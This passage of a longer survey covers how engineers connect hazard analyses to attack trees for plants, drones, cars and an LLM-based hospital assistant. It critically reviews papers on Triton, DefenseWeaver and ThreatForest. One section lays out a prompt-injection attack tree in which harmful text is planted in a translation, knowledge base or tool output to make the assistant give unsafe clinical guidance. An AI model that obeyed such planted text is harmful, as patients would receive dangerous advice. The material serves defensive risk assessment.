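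EASA's guidance, AMC 20-42, recognizes ED-202A, which describes the security process, and ED-203A. The American body RTCA publishes the same documents as DO-326A and DO-356A. EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) has since replaced ED-202A, mainly to improve the guidance on analyzing later changes to an aircraft. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) describes a new document that answers manufacturers' questions about ED-202B and ED-203A, but still lists ED-202A as the version that AMC 20-42 recognizes. Manufacturers may therefore have to reconcile the industry's current process with the older one that EASA's guidance recognizes.

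### Process plants: the Security PHA Review

Refineries and chemical plants use process hazard analysis (PHA) to find possible accidents and check the safeguards against them. The US labor regulator requires hazardous plants to do a PHA and revalidate it every five years, according to *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019). The most common form is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team divides the plant into sections, considers possible deviations in each one, such as high pressure, low temperature or reverse flow, and records the cause, consequence and safeguards for each deviation.

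In a Security PHA Review, engineers go through these records again with an attacker in mind. Marszal (2016), in *Security process hazard analysis review*, sets out the steps:

1. Decide whether someone who has taken over the plant's control system could bring about the cause. If not, go to the next scenario.
2. Decide the same for each safeguard. If even one is out of the attacker's reach, go to the next scenario.
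3. If the attacker could bring about the cause and defeat every safeguard, look up how severe the consequence is and set the required level of cybersecurity accordingly.

Marszal's main example is a reactor in which a chemical reacts with hydrogen over several beds of catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so the plant injects cool hydrogen between the beds. If one of these flows stops, the next bed heats up, the reaction speeds up and produces still more heat, and eventually the vessel and its piping melt open. The hazard study had already listed this scenario. The review goes through it like this:

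| Part of the scenario | Could an attacker control it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: the hydrogen valve closes | Yes | The plant's control computer moves the valve |
| Two safeguards: operators respond to alarms | Yes | The alarms come from the same computer, and the attacker could turn them off and freeze the display at its last normal reading |
| One safeguard: an automatic safety function | Yes | It runs on a programmable controller, and the attacker could freeze its output |

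The hazard study predicted that the resulting fire would kill one person. Under the operating company's criteria, this required security level 2 on a scale of four, which protects against attackers with simple means and few resources. Marszal changes the example so that the reactor releases toxic gas and kills several people outside the plant. The required level rises to 4, which protects against well-resourced specialists. Most plants could reach that level only through difficult and expensive changes.

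Another option is to add a safeguard that an attacker can't reach through a computer. Plants already use many of these, including pressure relief valves, check valves and mechanical devices that stop a machine when it spins too fast. None of the mechanical ones would stop this reaction, so Marszal proposes an analog copy of the safety function. A second temperature sensor sends an electrical signal to a simple relay, which cuts power to the valve if the reactor gets too hot. Because the copy uses no software, the scenario no longer requires any security level.

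Each scenario in the review amounts to a small attack tree, with an AND node joining the cause to the defeat of every safeguard. The review therefore gives a red team a shortlist of test goals, each with a severity. It doesn't cover how an attacker would take over the control system, so the team would still have to build that part of the tree.

Marszal and McGlone argue that other cybersecurity methods focus on the computers and reveal little about the plant. An analyst can list every flaw in a controller without learning that one closed valve could melt a reactor. This is a good reason to start from the hazard study, though both work for Kenexis, a consultancy that sells risk assessments to plants. Marszal also wrote that companies were adopting the method very rapidly, but he gave no figures. The test itself, which looks for scenarios in which an attacker could control the cause and every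 barrier, has wider support. ISA, the professional society for automation engineers, included it in a 2017 technical report, according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World*. The international standard IEC 61511 now requires a security risk assessment for safety systems.

The review can miss some attacks. It counts a relief valve as safe because no computer controls it, but a worker with a wrench could still disable it. The vaccine store's temporary worker, who cut the power by hand, would be outside its scope. The rows of a hazard study also tend to describe one initial failure at a time. An attacker who controls the whole system could cause several at once, and a relief valve large enough for one stuck valve may be too small for three.

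The method also needs a hazard study, and some industries rely on prescriptive codes instead. Marszal and McGlone give the example of a boiler code that requires the fuel valves to close if the gas pressure rises too high. The code omits the reason, which is that the extra gas could blow out the flame, collect and then explode. They add that this reason would interest attackers as well as defenders. A plant with a good hazard study should therefore protect it, since an intruder could use it to choose targets.

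### Triton and the independence of safeguards

In 2017, attackers reached the kind of safeguard that Marszal had marked as vulnerable a year earlier. They targeted a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written for the US research organization MITRE. They installed malware, now known as Triton, that could reprogram the refinery's safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous.

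A US grand jury later charged a programmer at a Russian defense ministry institute. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment alleges that the conspirators wanted the safety system to let the refinery run dangerously while everything appeared normal. These allegations have not been proved in court.

The safety system was supposed to be independent of the ordinary control system, but an intruder who can reach both removes that independence, as the single email did in the vaccine store. Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems* reports that the security company FireEye investigated the attack and found that the intruder could already have shut the plant down through the control system, but went on to attack the safety controllers as well. Jeffries and colleagues explain that this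 was possible because the refinery had not properly separated the safety network from the others, and poor security practices had left the controllers open to reprogramming.

The attack failed because the safety controllers detected a problem with the malware and stopped the plant. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* quotes the FBI's explanation that software bugs in Triton caused the problem. The controllers failed safely, which counts in favor of their design. But they reacted to those bugs rather than to a dangerous process, and the next attacker's code might have fewer bugs. Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have confirmed in test environments that Triton can do what its creators intended.

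Triton shows that the same attacker can reach two physically separate systems, though a single case can't show how often safeguards fail together. Jeffries and colleagues recommend separating the networks and adding physical protections such as relief valves, and they note that safety systems built from relays are less exposed to cyberattack. Marszal's review leads to similar advice. After marking both digital systems as vulnerable, engineers would look for a safeguard in the plant that doesn't depend on either.

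The refinery's main support provider for the safety system did not at first realize that the failures had a security cause, and the company called in security specialists only when the failures continued. The indictment mentions two emergency shutdowns. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attack techniques, the refinery stopped production for more than a week. EASA has this kind of situation in mind when it tells manufacturers to consider an attack as a possible cause of a malfunction. A red team's test goal for a plant could include checking whether the operators report a tampered safety controller as a possible attack or just replace it.

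Whether Triton was a new route depends on how detailed the attack tree is. Marszal's article already included an attacker who freezes the output of a safety controller, so Triton is a new instance of a route in his version of the tree. A more detailed tree, with branches for each known way into the controller, would probably not have included Triton, because the malware used a previously unreported flaw in the controller's built-in software. It is unknown whether the refinery's own engineers had foreseen the attack. Jeffries and colleagues write that no one has confidently identified the company, and its hazard study is not public.

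### SAFT-GT: joining fault trees to generated attack trees

Marszal's review relies on engineers to decide what an attacker could control. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, automate part of that work for systems whose software changes while they run. Their toolchain, SAFT-GT, generates attack trees from the installed software and joins them to fault trees that safety experts draw by hand. Their example is a drone that might search fields for hidden animals before a harvest, and the hazard is that it crashes into a person.

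The safety expert's fault tree includes ordinary causes such as a damaged rotor, a miscalculated path or lost control messages. The expert also marks where an attacker could cause the same event, noting which part of the system the attacker would have to affect and what kind of damage a flaw would have to allow. For example, an attacker who wants to make the drone lose its control messages needs a flaw that can seriously disrupt the software components that exchange them.

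SAFT-GT then builds the rest of the tree:

1. It records which software components are running and how data flows between them.
2. It lists the libraries and packages that each component depends on, with their versions.
3. It searches public databases for known flaws in those versions and turns the results into small attack trees.
4. It attaches these trees to the marked places in the fault tree wherever the affected part and the type of damage match.

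The drone's fault tree contains general events such as "messages get lost", while a vulnerability database lists specific flaws, such as one in a single version of a messaging library. Security and modeling experts therefore wrote reusable fragments to link the two. In one fragment, an attacker disables a computer by disabling any of the components running on it. SAFT-GT uses such a fragment to connect the drone's lost messages to a known flaw that lets an attacker flood the messaging library with traffic.

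The toolchain also estimates the average time until the hazard occurs. For each known flaw, it takes the estimated probability of exploitation from the public Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). If that probability is *s* over 30 days, the attack rate per day is −ln(1 − *s*) / 30. A score of 10% gives an average wait of about 285 days, and a score of 1% gives about eight years. The drone's control software can use the estimate to choose a safer configuration.

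These times are rough. An EPSS score covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so it doesn't measure whether anyone wants to attack this drone. The researchers also say in one passage that the score covers twelve months but use 30 days in the formula, which changes the rate considerably. They acknowledge that specialists disagree about whether to combine random failures and deliberate attacks in one probability, and they recommend using the results only to compare configurations of the same system.

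The researchers tested the speed of the SAFT-GT toolchain on a laboratory quadcopter with 21 software components. It found 265 software dependencies and 77 known flaws that could contribute to a hazard. It produced 11 attack trees, six of them from a text search that is more likely to return irrelevant flaws. The largest combined tree, for injury to a person, grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. The whole process took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the databases and listing dependencies. The final calculation took a few seconds. The researchers call trees of this size rather unrealistic, since they kept the doubtful matches to see whether the toolchain could handle them.

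Seven researchers also assessed SAFT-GT in a two-hour workshop. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, and one was neutral. Only one rated it applicable in practice, and the other six were neutral. Most were also neutral about the relevance of combining the two kinds of tree, which is the toolchain's central idea. The participants had seen presentations of the software but had not used it, and they knew more about safety than security.

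No one attacked the drone, so the evaluation doesn't show whether any of the generated routes works. One expert pointed out that SAFT-GT generates no attack tree for a component if the databases list no flaws for it. Other experts raised physical interference with the hardware and attacks on the mechanism that reconfigures the drone.

SAFT-GT could still reveal new routes to a known hazard. For example, the toolchain can find that a library several layers down can make a drone lose its messages, which a safety expert is unlikely to know. It can't add a hazard, because every root comes from a fault tree that a person has drawn. The researchers also limit the analysis to attacks that lead to a failure, which usually excludes data theft. But one of their three fault trees is labeled "spying", so the toolchain can handle a privacy harm once someone has written it down as a hazard.

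### MIL-STD-882E and the missing tree for an AI system

The drone's software was conventional. For AI, the closest thing to an aviation-style hazard list is the US Navy exercise with two package-delivery robots. The full paper on it, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), explains how the exercise follows MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard.

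MIL-STD-882E classifies safety-related software by how much control it has, from autonomous software down to software that only influences a decision. Engineers combine this category with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index, and the FHA is the main analysis for assigning both. If a failure could be catastrophic, autonomous and semi-autonomous software get index 1, which requires the most checking, and software with a redundant safeguard gets index 2.

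Index 1 is a problem for AI because it requires engineers to analyze the code itself, while a trained model's behavior comes largely from its training data. Testing every possible input is also impractical, even for small systems. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore recommend reducing the AI's autonomy, for example by having a person or conventional software check its decisions. They also advise engineers to justify using AI for the function at all.

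The exercise revealed no gap in how the FHA identifies which AI functions matter for safety, because severity and autonomy don't depend on how a function works inside. That conclusion may not extend to general-purpose agents. Engineers could list the functions of each model in the robots because it had a narrow job, such as recognizing the recipient or controlling the robot's walk, but the vaccine store's agent could do many things that nobody had listed.

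The Navy team treated package theft as a safety concern, although engineers would normally leave theft to security specialists. Its safety analysis therefore includes someone trying to steal a package, which is relevant to red teaming, but the paper has no attack tree for that threat.

A search of research preprints from 2024 onward found no attack tree for an AI system whose root came from an FHA, though one may exist, especially in company or military documents. The nearest match was *MATRA* (2026), a method for agents. Its trees start from an "impact scenario", a serious consequence that the analyst wants to examine, and divide it into the attacker's objectives, general techniques and specific entry points. An FHA row could serve as an impact scenario, but the method doesn't require one. An older paper, *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2023), covers inputs altered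 to fool a machine-learning model. It separates the model's nodes from those for conventional software and calculates the chance of success and the minimum number of queries an attacker needs.

The Navy's FHA would be a good place to start such a tree. Its worst outcome, a robot delivering its hazardous package to the wrong person, would be the root. The robots must arrive together because the recipient will leave after receiving the first package. An attacker could therefore block one robot's path until the recipient has gone, and the robot might then mistake a bystander for the recipient. An AND node under the root would join the delay and the mistaken identity. The delay requires only an obstacle, not an attack on the AI, and the mistake might need no attacker, since the scenario includes people who look like the recipient. Testers who examined only the image recognition would miss the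 delay, which makes recognition mistakes more dangerous.

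## Cars: attack trees written by language models and checked by penetration tests

The US Navy's hazard table for its delivery robots had no accompanying attack tree. Carmakers have to connect hazard analysis with attack trees, because UN Regulation No. 155, introduced in 2021, requires them to assess the risk of attacks throughout a vehicle's life. They do this with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the car industry's standard procedure for listing and rating attacks on a vehicle. Drawing attack trees by hand is slow, and some companies now have language models write them.

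### From hazard to damage scenario

The standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out the TARA. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through the standard's example of a car's headlamps. The analysts start with something worth protecting, here the signal that switches the headlamps on and off, and ask what would happen if someone tampered with it. They describe the result as a damage scenario, which is a bad consequence for road users. Here, the headlamps go out while the car is traveling at medium speed at night, and it hits a tree. The analysts grade the impact as severe, the highest of four grades.

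They then write a threat scenario, which describes how an attacker could cause the damage, in this case by forging a signal that turns the lamps off. Next they look for attack paths, such as getting into the navigation computer over Bluetooth and sending the forged signal from there. Finally, they rate the feasibility of each path on another four-grade scale and look up a risk value from 1 to 5 in a grid, where severe damage and medium feasibility give a 4.

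A safety engineer would also list headlamps that go out at night as a hazard. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), analysts must derive a TARA's safety ratings from ISO 26262, the industry's standard for dangerous malfunctions, so the two analyses share a scale. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate not only severity but also how often drivers face the dangerous situation and how well they could control the car. The headlamp example uses only the severity rating and combines it with the feasibility of the attack. EASA similarly replaces an aircraft's failure rate with the difficulty of an attack.

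Analysts can still disagree about the grade. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates headlamps going out at night as major, which is one grade lower and would reduce the risk value from 4 to 3. Marques and colleagues also got a 3 when they took their ratings from a public catalog of attack patterns.

Analysts doing a TARA rate safety, financial, operational and privacy damage. The leak of patients' records, which had no row in the vaccine store's table, would count as privacy damage. Someone still has to think of it, and ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes no method for assessing damage scenarios. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* cites earlier work that extracts security information from fault trees and other safety analyses, but this would help only with safety damage.

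The risk value also depends on how well the analysts search for attack paths. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the feasibility of the easiest one, according to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026). Analysts who miss that path will rate the risk too low.

### How DefenseWeaver writes a tree

At the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, presented DefenseWeaver, a program that uses a language model to write attack trees for one function of a car at a time. An analysis of a single function, such as locking the doors, can include details that an overview of the whole vehicle leaves out, such as a debugging port on one chip. DefenseWeaver works in seven steps:

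1. An engineer draws the components and their connections, and records the hardware, software versions and interfaces of each.
2. The engineer writes a threat scenario, with an objective, a target component and one or more entry points. For example, the attacker wants to disable the door controller and starts from the infotainment unit (the computer behind the car's screen) or the diagnostic socket.
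3. Ordinary software finds every path from the entry points to the target and discards components that aren't on any path.
4. It cuts the paths into pieces. Each piece is one component with its direct connections and a single link to the next component.
5. A language model, the "constructor", writes a small tree for each piece. It first lists the component's weak points, then works out what the attacker needs from that component, and then writes the steps and joins them with AND or OR.
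6. A second model, the "assembler", joins the small trees. It attaches each one to the step in the next tree that uses the link between the two components. If the trees don't fit together, it sends them back to the constructor. It also deletes steps that the user has ruled out, such as deceiving people or damaging hardware.
7. A third model, the "assessor", rates the feasibility of each step and the impact of the threat scenario, and these give the risk value.

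The deletions in step 6 can remove real routes, such as cutting a cable by hand.

The assessor scores each step on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. A path gets the highest score of any of its steps in each category, and the root gets the scores of the easiest path. A path with ten fairly difficult steps can therefore score the same as a path with one such step, although most attackers would find the first path harder.

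The constructor and the assessor both use examples from reports by human experts. The researchers started with 116 expert-checked threat scenarios, containing more than 1,000 small trees and about 5,000 feasibility scores. They trained the constructor further on the trees. The assessor searches the collection for similar steps and uses their scores as a guide. The researchers found that searching could mislead the constructor, because it might return examples for the wrong operating system. When a company's engineers correct a tree, the correction is added to the collection. The underlying model is GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so a newer model might well write better trees.

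### Eleven attack paths that worked

The researchers used DefenseWeaver in four real projects, each on a component of a different car. They wrote one threat scenario per car, generated a tree, and looked for attack paths with at least medium feasibility. They then tried to carry out these attacks in penetration tests, in which testers attack a real system with its owner's permission. Eleven paths worked, all with a risk value of at least 3. The paper describes one of these attacks for each car.

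| Car | Threat scenario | What the attack relied on | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disable the door controller | A known flaw in outdated software | 3 |
| B | Disable the door controller | An exposed debugging port and a known flaw in the operating system | 4 |
| C | Install unauthorized software on the cockpit computer | Secret keys stored in the car, and an update that continued after a failed integrity check | 4 |
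| D | Unlock the doors without the owner's permission | Interference with the key's distance check, plus a relay of its signal | 5 |

Cars A and B had the same threat scenario and chain of components, from the infotainment unit through a gateway, which passes messages between the car's networks, to the door controller. Car A's gateway ran an old encryption library with a published flaw, while car B's had a newer version but also a debugging port that car A's lacked. DefenseWeaver produced different trees for the two cars because it had these details. The penetration tests are much better evidence than the routes SAFT-GT generated for a drone, because nobody tried those routes.

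Yang and colleagues don't say how many paths they tried without success, so the 11 successes don't show how often DefenseWeaver's paths work. In car B, the testers connected directly to the gateway's debugging port, although the threat scenario named the infotainment unit as the entry point. An attacker who could reach only the infotainment unit couldn't have taken this path. A test goal that stated the attacker's access, like those for the vaccine store, would have ruled out the debugging-port path or required a separate goal for an attacker with physical access.

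It is also unclear whether any of the 11 paths was new to the carmakers. The manufacturers and suppliers confirmed and fixed the weaknesses, but they may already have known about some of them. The researchers call the attack methods "beyond the scope of existing threat libraries", which means the paths were missing from standard lists. They may still have been in the makers' own analyses, which are confidential.

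None of the paths is a new hazard, because the researchers had written each tree's root in advance. Car A's path is probably a new instance of a known route, since most trees would have a branch for known flaws in outdated software. Car D's is the strongest candidate for a new route. Thieves can unlock some cars by relaying the signal of a distant key, and the newest systems use a second radio to measure how far away the key is. DefenseWeaver combined the relay with interference that left the car relying on an old measurement. The engineer had entered a note that the second radio was meant to prevent relay attacks, which gave the program a useful hint about which safeguard to defeat.

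The researchers also applied DefenseWeaver to a drone and a ship's electronic chart system but did not attack either. It reproduced the attack paths from earlier studies and added one more path for each system, but other publications had already described both.

### What "outperformed" measured

Yang and colleagues write that DefenseWeaver outperformed human experts. Seven security professionals each drew attack trees for six systems: the four car components, the drone and the ship's chart system. At least four weeks later, they graded all the trees except their own from 1 to 4. They didn't know that a language model had written some of them. The average grades were as follows.

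| Quality | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the system's real components | 3.71 | 2.58 |

The biggest difference is in novelty. A grade of 1 meant a tree had no new attack methods, and a 3 meant it had two or three the grader didn't expect. Other specialists therefore found unexpected attack methods more often in DefenseWeaver's trees, though the paper's figure of 105% higher novelty means little on a scale that starts at 1. The top grade for detail went to steps with a concrete example, such as a published flaw, and the constructor's training would have made it more likely to include these.

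The paper's text claims that DefenseWeaver's trees scored at least as high as the experts' on every quality in all six systems, but in the appendix the experts' trees scored higher on lack of repetition for three of the four car components. The text also says that all seven reviewers graded DefenseWeaver's trees, but their grades for the car components are all multiples of 0.2, which five reviewers could produce but seven could not.

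DefenseWeaver took 26 seconds per tree, and the experts took 36 minutes. That speed is useful to a company with hundreds of threat scenarios. Engineers at the carmaker Xiaomi and the supplier UAES have used DefenseWeaver to generate more than 8,200 trees. But nobody tested the experts' trees on the cars, so it's unknown whether DefenseWeaver or the experts would have found more working attacks. A specialist working alone for 36 minutes may also do worse than a team that has worked on the car for years.

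### What models know about an unfamiliar car

DefenseWeaver received detailed component data from the carmakers. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models can work out from public information, using four published attacks on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. The researchers gave eight models a description of each car's architecture, without its make and model, and a database of car attacks that excluded the one being tested. Each model made ten attempts per car, for a total of 320.

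In 95% of cases, the models at least partly identified how the attacker got in, and in 99% they at least partly identified the final effect on the vehicle. They at least partly identified the step where the attacker's code starts to run in only 15% of cases, because this step usually depends on software specific to the car. Of the 320 diagrams, 76.9% contained at least one invented element, such as a vulnerability number or a communication protocol. A team that tested every generated path would waste time on these.

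The average score for a feasible path was 66 out of 100 for the BMW and 34 for the Jeep. The researchers' reference version of the BMW attack used general steps, such as getting in through the USB interface, while the Jeep version named particular files and message codes. The models' scores therefore depended partly on how detailed the reference version was, and judgments about whether an attack is novel depend on this too.

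These scores may also overstate what the models can infer. Removing the database barely changed the average score (47.8 instead of 46.6), so the models relied mainly on their training, which may have included reports of these well-known attacks. The grader was one of the eight language models being tested, although two other models ranked the results similarly.

### More branches for each threat

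Generating more steps doesn't necessarily produce a better analysis. In *THREATFOREST*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Amazon Web Services that reads a cloud application's source code, lists threats and is designed to build one attack tree for each. They tried it on seven sample applications, including a chatbot, a travel-booking site and software for a car factory. However, the results list 100 trees for 84 threats overall, and only nine trees for the chatbot's twelve threats.

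For comparison, the same model also wrote the threats, trees and defenses in a single pass. It produced 87 attack steps per application this way, while ThreatForest produced 240. Three language models graded the results from 0 to 1, and a fourth could lower their grades but not raise them.

| | ThreatForest | Single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Grade for threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
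| Grade for attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Grade for matching steps to known techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Grade for proposed defenses | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest produced many more branches and slightly better trees, for about six times the cost. It did worst at matching attack steps to MITRE ATT&CK entries, and the graders accepted only 29% of its matches. ThreatForest used a separate text-comparison model for this, and the single-pass model did better by naming the techniques itself. A tester who used ThreatForest's matches to plan attacks would often look up the wrong technique.

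ThreatForest also writes its trees in parallel, so a stolen credential that can be used in two threats appears in two trees. An analyst has to notice the overlap afterwards, and in the vaccine store that kind of overlap mattered most to the risk.

Leo and colleagues ran no attacks. Language models assigned the published grades, and human review was intended as a later check. The graders were fairly strict, and a judge from another model family agreed with them within one grade 97.6% of the time. But two language models can agree that a step is realistic even if it would not work.

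### Who writes the roots

DefenseWeaver's users must supply the root of each attack tree, which is a threat scenario. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could learn to write threat scenarios from past TARA reports. That version would probably repeat the kinds of scenario that experts already write, so it would help new analysts more than experienced ones.

ThreatForest does write its own roots, in the form of threat statements. Each statement names an attacker, their access, an action and its consequences, much like a red team's test goal. In one, an insider with access to a chatbot's database reads users' conversations. Because ThreatForest reads the code, it could pick up details a hazard analyst might not know, such as that the vaccine store's agent opens the clinics' appointment lists. But the researchers didn't compare its threats with any that developers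 had already listed, so it isn't known whether ThreatForest found a new hazard. It wrote twelve threats for each of the seven applications, which suggests the number came from its instructions rather than from the risks in each application.

Researchers have also used language models for hazard analysis itself. STPA produces long lists, since a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to them. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, together with losses and hazards from the *STPA Handbook*, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged the results:

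| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The figure for unsafe control actions is plausible, though earlier studies with older methods found that at most about half of such results were correct. The figure for loss scenarios is harder to accept. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and the model linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to these hazards, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful, although the diagram showed an aircraft's brakes. The researchers argue correctly that a loss scenario may be linked directly to a hazard without an unsafe control action, but the hazard still has to be relevant to the aircraft.

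The study also measured only whether the items were acceptable, not whether the 50 unsafe control actions included the ones an expert would consider most important. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook's examples in training, since the handbook is public.

People supplied the losses and hazards in this study too. In a separate test, the model linked the hazard of exposing a bystander to radiation with the loss of physical injury, a connection that the handbook's example leaves out. This is a useful check on an existing list, but the model was given both entries and didn't have to think of a missing hazard or loss.

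Automation has therefore helped most in extending trees below roots that people chose, where it can suggest new routes and many new instances. The evidence that it finds new hazards is much weaker. The extra branches also create more work for testers. Yang and colleagues report ratings for 101 threat scenarios in one car network. They recommend penetration testing at a risk value of 3 or more, which 37 of the scenarios reached. *STAF* (2025), which proposes using language models to turn car attack trees into tests, describes this conversion as still largely manual. If a red team spends all its time on those 37 scenarios, it will have none left for the open-ended testing that could reveal a harm missing from the list.

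## A hospital assistant: attack trees built on clinical harm

Carmakers had to write the root of each attack tree before DefenseWeaver could fill in the rest. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) chose three roots for a hospital assistant that uses a language model to answer questions from patients and clinicians. In these roots, an attacker interferes with medical procedures, leaks patients' records, or cuts off access to them. A follow-up, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), adds defenses to the trees and compares them.

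### The system and its three roots

The assistant exists only as a design. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, adapted it from openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots. It has five components:

- The web application takes users' questions and shows them the answers.
- The healthcare platform stores patients' records.
- The orchestrator, an agent, plans the work, calls the other components and keeps intermediate results.
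- External resources supply translations, medical knowledge and data analysis.
- The language model does the reasoning and writes the answer.

The researchers used STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types such as tampering and denial of service, to look for threats to each component. They took specific attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI, and from OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language model applications, and added ordinary cyberattacks. The three roots correspond to the standard aims of computer security, which are to keep data correct, secret and available.

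The roots are therefore security goals in clinical terms that were not derived from a clinical hazard table, which affects what the trees can contain. The 2025 threat model assumes that the language model's answers are trustworthy, so it excludes overreliance on the model. An FHA of the function "recommend a treatment" would probably start with a clinician following wrong advice, whether the error came from an attacker or from the model itself.

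### One branch and its ordered steps

The root "intervene in medical procedures" is an OR node with five branches: prompt injection, poorly managed sessions, manipulation of the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and interception of the web connection. In the follow-up, each path has three layers. The preconditions are what must already have gone wrong, the execution is the attack itself, and the final impact is the harm named at the root. The prompt-injection branch looks like this:

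| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Preconditions: control what reaches the model | Steal a user's login, OR take over a user's computer, OR misuse one's own account, OR steal an access key, OR intercept the connection |
| Execution: deliver the harmful text | Put it directly into the conversation, OR hide it in something the assistant consults, such as a translation, a medical knowledge base or a tool's output |
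| Final impact | The assistant gives unsafe clinical guidance |

A sequential AND joins the first two layers, so the attacker must meet a precondition before delivering the text. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines this kind of node. In its example, an attacker can take over a file server in two ways. One is to get an ordinary user's access and then exploit a flaw that only such a user can reach. The other is to exploit two flaws in the login software, in either order.

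Jhawar and colleagues represent each route as a small diagram, with ordered steps one after another and unordered steps side by side. The order of steps affects calculations such as how long an attack takes. If every step takes an hour, two attackers working together can complete two unordered steps in one hour but need two hours for two ordered steps.

Dividing a path into layers also helps defenders choose between making it harder to get in, making the attack itself harder, and limiting the damage. But the prompt-injection branch requires one of the five preconditions for every injection, even though someone who plants text in a medical knowledge base doesn't need a user's login, computer or connection. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a set of medical prompt-injection tests, includes this attacker, who controls only a document that the model retrieves. A red team that took its test goals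 straight from the branch would leave this attacker out.

### Which risks scored highest

In their first risk assessment, Nagaraja and Bahsi score only the goal of interfering with medical procedures. They divide it into four risks and rate the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on how much clinical knowledge the most feasible attack path requires and how technically difficult it is. An impact of 5 means life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system, and 3 means recoverable harm to one patient. The risk score is the product of the two ratings.

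| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorized procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Prompt injection is the most feasible path to the top two risks because it needs neither medical knowledge nor special access. The lowest score is debatable. The researchers give mixed-up patient information an impact of 3 because such errors usually affect one interaction and staff can often reverse them. But if the mix-up hides an allergy, the patient could get the same dangerous drug as in the second row, which has an impact of 4.

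The follow-up covers all three goals and replaces the likelihood ratings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the software industry's standard for rating flaws. CVSS rates how easy a flaw is to exploit, based on the attacker's distance from the system, the complexity of the attack, the access rights it needs, and whether a user has to do something. For each step in a tree, the researchers find a published flaw in other software that resembles the step and use its rating. A path gets the rating of its harder layer, and wherever the attacker has a choice, the easiest option counts. The researchers then add a fixed amount for the impact at the root.

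This scoring barely separates the branches. Of the 15 branches under the three goals, 13 score 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks can start from the internet without special access and that each goal has the same impact, which gives many different attacks the same score. They recommend using the scores mainly to rank defenses, and looking at the tree itself to see how the risks differ.

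### How defenses change the scores

An attack-defense tree includes the defender's actions as well as the attacker's. *ADTool* (2013), which presents software for drawing these trees, describes them as a game in which each player can counter any of the other's nodes. In an example from *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012), an attacker can target a server from inside or outside the organization, or steal it. A firewall counters the outside attack but wouldn't prevent the theft.

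In the hospital trees, a defense makes an attacker's step harder but doesn't remove it. For example, a strong second login check lowers the exploitability score for stealing a user's login from 2.84 to 1.23. The easiest steps in the trees score 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi recalculate the prompt-injection path for four sets of defenses and give each set a cost level from 1 to 4, which reflects engineering work, equipment, upkeep and inconvenience.

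| Defenses | Exploitability of preconditions | Exploitability of execution | Final score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up incoming text and separate it from instructions | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

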